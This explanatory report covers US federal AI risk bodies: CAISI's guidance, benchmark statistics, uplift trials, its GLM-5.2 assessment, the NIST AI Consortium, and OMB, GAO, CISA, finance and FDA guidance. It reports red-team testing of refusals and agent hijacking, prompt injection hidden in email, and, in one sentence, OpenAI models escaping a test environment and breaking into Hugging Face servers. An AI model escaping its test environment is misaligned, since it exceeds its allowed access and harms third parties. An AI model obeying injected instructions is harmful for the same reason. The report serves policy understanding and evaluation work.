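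The taskforce's members contribute experts and technical facilities. Together they develop new evaluation methods, assess risks and carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm. They work on areas including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The taskforce continued after the change of mandate, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

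### Guidance on misuse

The institute's first major guidance was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). The institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, a few days before the change of administration. A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model that people could also use to cause serious harm. The guidance covers deliberate misuse, such as a criminal asking for help with a cyberattack, but not accidents.

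AI 800-1 sets a developer seven objectives, which follow a model from planning to use:

1. Anticipate how people might misuse the model, preferably before training it.
2. Make a plan for managing that risk, including how much of it would be unacceptable.
3. Prevent theft of the model.
4. Measure the risk of misuse.
5. Make sure the risk is under control before deployment.
6. Watch for misuse after deployment and respond to it.
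7. Tell the public enough about the risk and how the company manages it.

The order matters most for the risk of theft, because a company that finishes its safety tests before securing the model's weights may not discover that the model is dangerous until somebody has copied it.

AI 800-1 is more specific than the AI RMF because it covers one kind of risk from one kind of model, but it still leaves the developer to decide how much risk is too much. In the second draft, the institute put more emphasis on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and other models. This is a sensible way to think about misuse, since a model that only repeats information from a library book doesn't add much danger. Assessing marginal risk requires measuring both what the model can do and what people could do without it.

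### Guidance on benchmarks

CAISI released a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, in early 2026 and, Executive Gov reported, asked for public comments. The draft's advice follows the stages of an evaluation, from choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose, to running it, to analysing and reporting the results.

Each stage can go wrong in ways that the final score doesn't show. A benchmark of school mathematics is a poor guide to whether a model can do a company's accounts. A model may have seen the answers during training, or an agent with internet access may look them up. Two evaluators can get different scores from the same model if they give it different instructions, tools or amounts of computing power. A reader can judge a score of 75% only if the evaluator reports these choices.

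NIST followed with a paper on the statistics of benchmark results. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider set of questions the benchmark is supposed to represent. Executive Gov notes that the two can differ and need separate calculations. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and would give the same answers every time. Its accuracy on those questions is exactly 80%. If they are a random sample of the wider set, its accuracy on that set could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Another model that scored 84% on the same benchmark might therefore be no better.

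The paper recommends a family of statistical models that estimate performance while accounting for differences between questions. These models can quantify uncertainty more precisely than simple averages if the evaluator specifies them correctly.

### Measuring uplift

SP 2400-801, a draft that NIST released on 24 November 2026, is about uplift, which is how much a model helps a person. Uplift is closer than a benchmark score to what a security official wants to know, because a model could answer 90% of the questions in a virology exam and still add little to the abilities of a trained virologist, or of a beginner who cannot handle laboratory equipment.

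The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. Researchers recruit people with similar skills and randomly assign them to attempt the same task with or without the AI model. In an invented example with 100 people in each group, 45 succeed with the model and 30 without it, so the estimated uplift is 15 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 13 points, so the true uplift could be as low as 2 points or as high as 28. Halving that margin would take about four times as many people. Running such a large trial is very difficult when participants need weeks in a laboratory, and the developer may have released a better model by the time they finish.

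The result also depends on what the comparison group may use. If its members have only the internet, the trial measures everything the model adds, but if they also have last year's AI model, it measures only the improvement since then. A developer that always chose the second comparison could report a small uplift for every new model even as the total uplift grew large.

Trials of dangerous tasks have a further problem, because researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon. They have to use a harmless substitute, such as growing a safe microbe, and then judge how well success at the substitute predicts success at the real task. That judgment requires the kind of expertise that the TRAINS agencies have, as well as good statistics.

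### An example: the GLM-5.2 assessment

The institute's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how it tests models. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July.

CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then compared the model with others on nine benchmarks. The table gives the scores on six of them as percentages. CAISI reports margins of at most 4.5 points for these scores.

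| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewrite software tools in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
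| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve advanced high school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

All four models get nearly everything right on the mathematics and science tests, so those tests hardly separate them. On the two software tests, GLM-5.2 is only 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI created and keeps private. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability roughly between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

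Developers may have trained their models on public tests or similar material, which could explain the gap. The tests also require different skills, so contamination may not explain all of it. Either way, the result is a good reason to have a public institute with private benchmarks, since a company's customers can't easily write their own.

CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability level θ and each task a difficulty level δ, and estimates them from the pattern of successes and failures. The probability that a model succeeds at a task is then

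p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

On CAISI's published scale, a model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Another 400 points of capability multiplies the odds of success by ten, which raises the probability from 50% to 91%. CAISI fitted the overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, including some older ones.

By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That puts it about six months behind the American models overall and four months behind in cyber tasks. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

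The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused in ten tasks that required building a working exploit. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. Publicly available attacks never hijacked it when it was an agent handling email, calendars and documents.

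The good results on refusals offer limited reassurance, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing. CAISI says its tests measured only how easily people could misuse the model through prompts. CAISI also tested the American models without filters that the public versions have, so its capability comparison overstates what ordinary users can get from them. An attacker might get more help from GLM-5.2 than from the public version of Opus 4.8, even though GLM-5.2 is the weaker model.

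### Who controls the institute?

The institute had two directors between April and July 2026. The White House removed the first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that observers attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Department of Energy and the research organisation MITRE, replaced Burns and resigned in July. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

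They had not done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press published a critical report on the institute, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a story from the news site The Information about a plan to move three senior officials to the White House.

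Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the institute's findings to please AI companies. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. Their argument has some force, since the institute seems to have had little influence over the decision on Mythos and Fable. But a testing body is useful to outsiders only if they believe its results, and an informal reporting line makes it hard for them to know who approved or changed a report.

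The institute also has little money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer also counts half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, and puts the institute's funding for the year at about $15 million.

### Has it stopped publishing?

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, signed that month, which directs other agencies to create a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came amid concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.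 Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models.

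By November the Associated Press was reporting that the institute had "stopped publishing its research". These are its main publications from September 2025 onwards:

| Date | Publication | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek models | Model assessment |
| Early 2026 | Draft AI 800-2 on benchmarks | Guidance |
| 1 May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Model assessment |
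| 17 July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Model assessment |
| October 2026 | Key practices for incidents involving AI agents | Guidance |
| 24 November 2026 | Draft SP 2400-801 on uplift | Guidance |

So the Associated Press's statement was too broad. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared more than five weeks after the reported instruction to pause. The institute also co-wrote NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which came out about three weeks before the Associated Press story. The draft on uplift came out about two weeks after the story.

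A narrower version of the complaint is better supported. The Associated Press also said that members of Congress had begun asking in August why the institute no longer published reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The three model assessments in the table all concern Chinese models and include some results for American models only for comparison. In late 2024, by contrast, AISI and its UK counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

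CAISI could publish scores and methods for a model from OpenAI or Google without printing its biological questions or any working exploit, as it did in its GLM-5.2 assessment. There is good reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model found a browser flaw could help an attacker repeat it, but that is a weak reason to publish nothing about American models.

### The bill to put the institute into law

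No statute establishes the institute, so a Commerce Secretary can rename it, change its mandate or close it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would give it a legal basis and a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many technical experts the institute could hire. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that capped new funding at $20 million at the time. Even if the bill passes, Congress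 would have to appropriate the money separately.

A legal basis would make it harder for an administration to close the institute, and might help it recruit people who want a stable job. It would not by itself require companies to submit their models. The bill orders a study of whether the institute needs more powers and whether it should leave NIST. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also wrote a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would move the institute elsewhere in the Commerce Department and have it license private auditors of AI models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor, but could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

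None of the 11 bills that cleared committee had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

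## What is the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and what does it produce?

The AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), now called the NIST AI Consortium, is a group of companies, universities, nonprofits and public bodies that work with NIST on measuring and testing AI. Members contribute expertise, data and models, and NIST decides what to publish. The documents carry NIST's name, so it is hard to tell how much the members shaped them.

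### Founding and growth

NIST invited organisations to join the consortium on 2 November 2023, three days after Executive Order 14110 assigned it many documents to write. The invitation, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as 88 FR 75276. It lists nine areas of work, including benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, environments for testing AI systems, red-teaming methods, tools for authenticating digital content, and research on how people make sense of AI.

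NIST (2023) asked for letters of interest by 2 December. It accepted them until 15 January 2024 and received more than 600, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium on 8 February with more than 200 members, and Mission Critical Magazine reported that the AI Safety Institute would house it. Membership had passed 280 by June and 290 by December.

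The members first met in person on 7 December 2024, at the University of Maryland. Six weeks later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind most of their work. NIST had expected to take new applications in 2025, but that June its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) still said it was not accepting new letters. NIST issued its next invitation in May 2026.

### Who belongs to it

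NIST last updated its public list of members on 20 October 2026. The list has 190 entries, three of them duplicates, which leaves 187 organisations.

| Type of member | Approximate number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 100 | OpenAI, Google, Boeing, JPMorgan Chase, the tractor maker Deere |
| Universities | 40 | Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Texas A&M |
| Trade and industry associations | 12 | Bank Policy Institute, National Retail Federation |
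| Other nonprofits and research institutes | 33 | RAND, Center for AI Safety, National Fair Housing Alliance |
| State governments | 1 | Kansas |
| Federal agencies | 1 | CISA |

Some members could fit more than one type, but companies make up roughly half the membership on any reasonable count. The list includes no city or county government.

In March 2026, NIST still counted more than 290 organisations, so the number fell by about 100 in seven months. NIST has not explained the drop. The most likely cause is that existing members had to sign an amended agreement after the name change, and many either refused or had not finished the paperwork. An organisation's absence therefore doesn't show that it objected to anything.

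The departures have still changed the consortium's makeup. The State of California, Stanford, Princeton and the model-sharing company Hugging Face were on the inaugural list from NIST (2024) but are not on the current one. Several groups that speak for consumers, workers or minorities are also no longer listed, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, UnidosUS and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions. Additions since the first list include Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Oracle, Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

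### How an organisation joins

To join the consortium, an organisation first sends NIST a letter of interest stating the role it would play, the expertise it would bring, and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would use. NIST estimates that writing the letter takes about five minutes. It expects to review applications about twice a year and selects from complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis.

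NIST then screens the applicant. If it approves, the two sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a US federal laboratory and an outside organisation. Federal law lets the laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities under a CRADA, but it cannot pay its outside partners. NIST may let bodies that cannot legally sign a CRADA join under a different agreement.

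The agreement must name everyone who will take part. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* applies this even to people who help informally or briefly, and a new team member cannot start until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming that person. These rules make it harder for a company to send whoever is free, but they also mean NIST knows exactly who is taking part.

Foreign organisations can join, and NIST encourages them to apply. Current members include the University of Genova in Italy, a research institute at Queen Mary University of London, and the Japanese start-up Citadel AI. Individuals cannot join, so an independent researcher would have to take part through a member organisation.

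### What members give and get

NIST expects members to provide expertise, models, data, products, project infrastructure, or meeting space, but it does not promise to use what they offer.

In return, members can do research with NIST and each other, and explain their problems directly to the people who write NIST's guidance. They also receive the complete list of the consortium's activities, which NIST does not publish. They get no endorsement of their products.

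A member company can argue for a change to a NIST draft, but NIST can reject the change, just as it can reject a public comment. Members do not vote on NIST's documents the way national bodies vote on ISO's.

In its March 2026 briefing, NIST listed the consortium's CRADA among the contracts that give its testing institute access to private benchmarks and to company data on how AI is spreading. This access may be one of the consortium's more valuable contributions, because a good private benchmark can take months to build and the institute is short of staff and money. NIST did not say which benchmarks came from consortium members and which came from organisations with their own agreements.

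### What the five working groups produced

The original consortium had five working groups. *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024), a presentation by NIST's chief AI adviser at the time, linked the groups to the tasks in Biden's executive order but did not assign a document to each one. The table therefore matches groups to documents by subject.

| Working group | Closest NIST document | Public evidence of the group's influence |
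|---|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | Generative AI Profile | One member reported taking part; members later worked on a reporting template for the profile |
| Synthetic content | Report on reducing the risks of synthetic content | None found; NIST credited a different group |
| Capability evaluations | Draft AI 800-1, on misuse | Members presented research on chemical and biological risks; NIST credited a different group for the draft |
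| Red-teaming | Draft AI 800-1 | None found; NIST credited a different group |
| Safety and security | Secure software guidance for generative AI; draft AI 800-1 | Members presented work on safeguards, with no clear link to either document |

The consortium's involvement is best documented for the Generative AI Profile. SIIA (2024), the trade association for the software and information industry, wrote in its comments on the draft that it was "pleased to participate in the development of that product" as a consortium member. This shows that the consortium was involved, but not that NIST changed anything as a result. SIIA also sent its recommendations through the public comment process, which was open to non-members too. That suggests it did not see consortium membership as a substitute for public comments.

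The "different group" in the table is the Generative AI Public Working Group, which NIST started in June 2023, before the consortium existed. NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* credits that group with supporting the synthetic content report and does not mention the consortium. NIST gives the group similar credit for AI 800-1. The consortium may also have contributed, since some organisations may have belonged to both groups and credits in government documents are often incomplete.

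The consortium's 200 member organisations also had little time to coordinate and influence the first drafts. NIST released drafts of the Generative AI Profile, the synthetic content report and the secure software guidance in late April 2024, less than twelve weeks after it announced the consortium's members. Members had a better chance to influence the final versions.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes three pieces of work that members presented in December 2024:

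- a voluntary template that organisations could use to report how they manage risk under the Generative AI Profile;
- research on how to evaluate whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, covering the model's capabilities, the likely threats and the methods of testing;
- an assessment of the difficulties in protecting models from deliberate misuse when a company offers them as an online service.

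These are sensible projects, and the template would address a weakness of the AI RMF, which gives users no standard way to report what they did. However, NIST's account of the meeting lists the subjects but not the findings.

The LF AI & Data Foundation, a consortium member that supports open-source AI projects, reported that people from its generative AI community had joined all five working groups. It said they joined to contribute to discussion and planned deliverables, but it did not name a finished document.

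FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* goes further, reporting that NIST has not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too harsh, given the account of the December meeting and the published lists of aims. But FedScoop is right on the main point, because an outsider cannot show that any given paragraph in a NIST document came from the consortium.

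### The change of May 2026

The White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST in July 2025 to convene "the NIST AI Consortium", using the new name ten months before NIST adopted it. NIST carried out the instruction in a Federal Register notice of 29 May 2026 (NIST, 2026; 91 FR 32007). The notice cites the Action Plan, Trump's January 2025 executive order on American leadership in AI, and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Act is the most durable of the three because a new president cannot revoke it.

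According to its announcement, NIST wants the renamed consortium to concentrate on measuring AI and on helping people develop and adopt it. Its goals include investment in science that uses AI and wider use of American AI products. The work falls to six task groups:

1. The testing, evaluation, verification and validation group works on a zero draft of a standard for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use.
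2. The annotation group supports a toolkit for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a NIST programme. Annotation usually means having people label a system's outputs, for example as correct or harmful, so that researchers can count them.
3. The evaluation and measurement methods group collects the gaps, obstacles and open questions in AI evaluation from organisations in different sectors, and ranks them by priority.
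4. The Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It looks for ways to reduce misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models.
5. The documentation cards group writes templates for recording the important facts about a dataset, a model, an AI system or a test.
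6. The chemical and biological security group shares methods for measuring and evaluating AI in those fields. It existed in the old consortium, and NIST is restarting it.

Comparing these groups with the old ones shows what NIST kept, dropped and added.

| Subject | Original consortium | Since May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of AI | Working group on capabilities | Groups on methods and on testing standards | Kept and expanded |
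| Chemical and biological security | Task group | Task group | Kept |
| Risk management for generative AI | Working group | No group of its own; annotation group assesses risks | Mostly dropped |
| Red-teaming, safety and security | Two working groups | No general group; BENGAL studies attacks | Narrowed |
| Synthetic content | Working group | No group of its own | Dropped as a group |
| Documentation | One of the areas of expertise NIST wanted | Task group | Expanded |
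| Drafts for standards organisations | General aim of helping industry standards develop | Task group | Added |
| Language models for intelligence analysis | None | BENGAL | Added |

Some subjects without a task group may return. The notice also names broader focus areas, which PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) says include healthcare, energy, agriculture, forensic science, secure data centres and the authentication of digital content. The article adds that NIST may set up separate groups for national security research, with stricter security rules and members that NIST alone chooses.

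The consortium's vocabulary has changed more than its work. In 2023 NIST asked applicants for expertise in any of 17 areas. The current application page lists 11. NIST removed safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, fairness, teamwork between people and AI, and methods for studying technology in its social setting. It added security vulnerabilities. Yet BENGAL has "bias" in its name and studies misinformation that reaches intelligence analysts. Misinformation is one of the subjects that the White House told NIST to remove from the AI RMF.

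Promoting American AI is harder to reconcile with measurement. If a task group found that a popular American model was unreliable in hospitals, publishing the result would help hospitals but hurt the model's sales. The two goals can coexist when products work well, but NIST has not said which takes priority when a product works poorly.

### What it has done since August

In its FAQs of late July 2026, NIST said it expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August. The clearest public sign of activity since then is the membership list of 20 October. NIST updated the application page the same day, and it now describes the consortium's subject as "super intelligence". Both pages still used the name NIST AI Consortium, although the testing institute had moved to a third name.

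NIST's public pages on the consortium mention no meetings or finished documents from the six task groups. NIST has published drafts on AI testing since August, but that doesn't show that the consortium wrote or changed them. Four months is a short time to produce even a preliminary standard.

### What members may say in public

When the consortium began, NIST published dozens of enthusiastic statements from members about why they had joined. Under the amended CRADA, members may now use only one approved paragraph about the consortium. It says that they are collaborating with NIST on measuring AI and that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products through the group. The FAQs add that "any further public statements should not be made" and that NIST will take "appropriate action" against members who go beyond the text.

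Members may share NIST's announcements on social media. If they want to publish something else, such as a newspaper opinion piece, they must send NIST the draft, and the consortium's staff will ask NIST's public affairs office to review and clear it. Presumably this applies only to articles about the consortium, though the FAQs do not specify.

NIST has a good reason for part of this rule, since a start-up could easily use "member of the NIST AI Consortium" to suggest that NIST had approved its product. Requiring an approved sentence prevents that, but a ban on misleading advertising would have been enough. The rule also appears to stop a university from saying that its task group has not met since September, or a nonprofit from saying that NIST ignored its advice.

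In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The current application page repeats most of that sentence but leaves out those words.

### Does industry have too much influence?

Companies that build AI help NIST decide how to measure it, and those methods could later appear in a law or a government contract. These companies have an interest in tests that their models pass and in templates without awkward questions.

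The number of companies in the consortium understates their potential influence. GitHub is listed separately from its owner, Microsoft, and several large developers are also represented by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded. Taking part requires unpaid staff time, which Google can spare more easily than a housing charity can. NIST has announced no rule for balancing interests within the consortium. OMB looks for balance in consensus standards bodies, but this is not a condition for an advisory and research group, so NIST is not obliged to limit the companies' share.

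But NIST can't learn how AI fails in practice without talking to the people who build and use it. When NIST announced the consortium, its adviser Jacob Taylor said the technology was emerging so quickly that the institute had to be "highly interactive" (ANSI, 2023). Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, and users bring different knowledge. In NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*, California offered its experience of writing guidelines for generative AI in public services, and Backpack Healthcare its experience with AI in children's mental health care. Neither is on the October 2026 list, which somewhat weakens the argument that the consortium gives NIST a broad range of experience to draw on.

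Companies also disagree with each other. A bank that buys a language model wants to know how the developer tested it, while the developer may prefer to keep that private. The members include sceptical outsiders such as METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models for dangerous behaviour. Members have no vote, so a majority of companies cannot force a text on NIST. A standards organisation can also rewrite or reject a zero draft.

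Excluding industry would therefore be a mistake. There is too little public information to show whether companies have captured the consortium. If NIST published short minutes, each task group's drafts and the changes that members requested, outsiders could check whether companies were getting what they asked for. NIST already publishes comments on many of its drafts, so this would not be a radical change. Of the six task groups, the one on chemical and biological security has the best reason to keep its discussions private.

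## Which other US federal bodies have issued AI risk guidance?

The federal documents from outside NIST differ most in whom they bind. OMB can give other agencies orders about their use of AI. Congress's auditors and the security agencies mostly offer criteria and advice, while bank regulators have power over banks. A 2026 executive order invites AI developers to show the government their most capable models before other organisations get them.

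### Rules for agencies' own use of AI

OMB issued its two main AI memoranda on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. They replaced memoranda from the Biden administration but kept much of the same structure.

M-25-21 applies its strictest rules to high-impact AI. A use of AI is high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The same language model can therefore be subject to these rules when an agency relies on it to decide disability claims but not when it drafts press releases. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, such as controlling an electrical grid or identifying criminal suspects, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

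An agency is not exempt just because a person signs off on each decision. If a caseworker sees a model's recommendation on every claim and accepts it 98% of the time, the model's output looks like a principal basis for the result, even though the agency could say that the caseworker decides.

For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment, in conditions that resemble real use.
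2. Complete an impact assessment, which covers the purpose, the data, the likely effects and the costs.
3. Monitor the AI's performance and any harm it does.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and a way to prevent serious harm if the AI fails.
6. Give people whom a decision affects a way to appeal.
7. Ask users and the public for feedback.

These practices resemble outcomes in the AI RMF, but an agency cannot choose which ones to follow. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put them in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must stop using the AI for that purpose.

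An agency can get around this in two ways. It can run a small pilot for a limited time, following the practices where it can. Its chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer has to track waivers, report them to OMB and publish a summary. Allowing waivers is sensible, since an agency shouldn't have to switch off a working flood warning system because an appeals process is late. But the officer is also responsible for encouraging the agency to adopt AI, and so has a reason to grant waivers generously.

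M-25-22 extends the rules to suppliers through their contracts. For example, a supplier may not train a commercial model on an agency's non-public data without explicit consent. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, which carries out a presidential order against what the administration calls "woke AI". Under it, agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and must ask suppliers for documents such as a model's acceptable use policy. M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems, so its minimum practices don't apply to some of the government's most dangerous uses of AI.

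### What auditors look for

GAO's AI Accountability Framework (June 2021) gives auditors 31 key practices for checking an agency's AI, grouped under governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each practice, it lists questions to ask and procedures for checking the answers. For example, if an agency says its training data are reliable, the auditor asks to see how the agency tested them. These questions and procedures make the framework more concrete than the AI RMF, which NIST published 19 months later.

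GAO used the framework in a February 2024 report on the Department of Homeland Security. The department had a tool that looked for personal information in cyber threat reports so that staff could remove it before sharing the reports. GAO checked whether the department had applied 11 of the framework's key practices to the tool. It had fully applied four, partly applied five, and not applied two, which concerned documenting where the data came from and assessing whether they were reliable. GAO also found that one of two cybersecurity systems in the department's public list of AI uses was not AI.

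An agency can reject GAO's recommendations. But GAO reports to Congress, which controls the agency's budget, and it publishes most of what it finds.

### Security guidance

CISA and the NSA publish guidance on attacks against AI systems and on the security weaknesses that AI systems can introduce. They usually publish it with foreign partners, most often the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Their joint guides cover secure development (November 2023), secure deployment (April 2024) and the protection of data used to train and run AI (May 2025).

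The joint guidance of May 2026, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, covers AI agents. An agent that can read email, open files and send payments is a bigger security problem than a chatbot, because anyone who tricks it, for example with an instruction hidden in an email, can use all of its access. The guidance sorts the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread through connected systems, and unclear accountability. It advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and to give an agent no more access than each task needs.

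That is good advice for companies that use agents, but the most serious incident happened at an AI developer. Two months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The October 2026 guidance from CAISSI, CISA and the NSA covers agents in training and testing, so it applies more closely to that case.

All this guidance is voluntary for companies, but CISA can issue binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow. Executive Order 14409 required it to issue such directives within 30 days to speed up the defence of civilian government systems.

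### Guidance for finance

In 2011, long before today's chatbots, the Federal Reserve and the OCC published guidance for banks on model risk, which is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. The agencies asked banks to have someone competent and independent challenge each important model, to check the theory behind it, and to compare its predictions with what happened. If a bank predicts that 2% of its borrowers will default and 5% do, it should find out why.

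The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that guidance in April 2026. The new version keeps the idea of independent challenge and lets banks put less effort into less important models. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators describe as new and fast-changing.

If the lender in the AI RMF example were a large national bank, the model risk guidance would apply to a conventional statistical model that scored applicants. It doesn't cover the bank's language model, even though that model processes the same applications and can reject the same people. The bank still has to manage the language model's risk, and the regulators expect its general controls to cover whatever the guidance omits.

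The exclusion is understandable, because checking the theory behind a credit score means examining a few dozen variables and their weights, and nobody can examine a language model's billions of weights that way. But the regulators could at least have asked banks to compare the model's decisions with what borrowers later did. The OCC's 2026 framework for examiners partly fills the gap by covering banks' use of AI in lending.

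In February 2026, the Treasury Department released more detailed guidance, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry nonprofit, developed with financial companies. It adapts the AI RMF into 230 control objectives, each a result that a safeguard should achieve. Firms first complete a questionnaire on how far they have adopted AI, and those just starting have fewer objectives to meet. The objectives partly address the complaint that the AI RMF is too general, because a bank's risk manager can assign each one to a named person and check it off.

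| Document | What it gives the lender | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury's framework | Control objectives that suit its stage of adoption | Voluntary |
| Model risk guidance, April 2026 | Methods for checking a conventional credit model, but not its language model | Departing from it is not a violation; unsafe practice can be |
| OCC's framework for examiners | A view of what the examiner will ask | Guides examiners' reviews |
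| Lending law | A duty to give refused applicants specific reasons | Binding |

None of the four sets a maximum gap in wrongful refusals between two groups, so the lender would still have to choose its own.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether many AI medical devices can go on sale. Its December 2024 guidance explains how a manufacturer can describe planned changes to a device's AI. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer must comply with the law behind it to sell the device legally.

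### How Executive Order 14409 works

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a system within 60 days for reviewing AI models that are very good at hacking. NIST's director has only a consulting role, although its institute already had testing agreements with the main developers.

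| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | They develop a classified benchmarking process for models' advanced cyber capabilities |
| 2 | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | The director determines the threshold for a "covered frontier model" |
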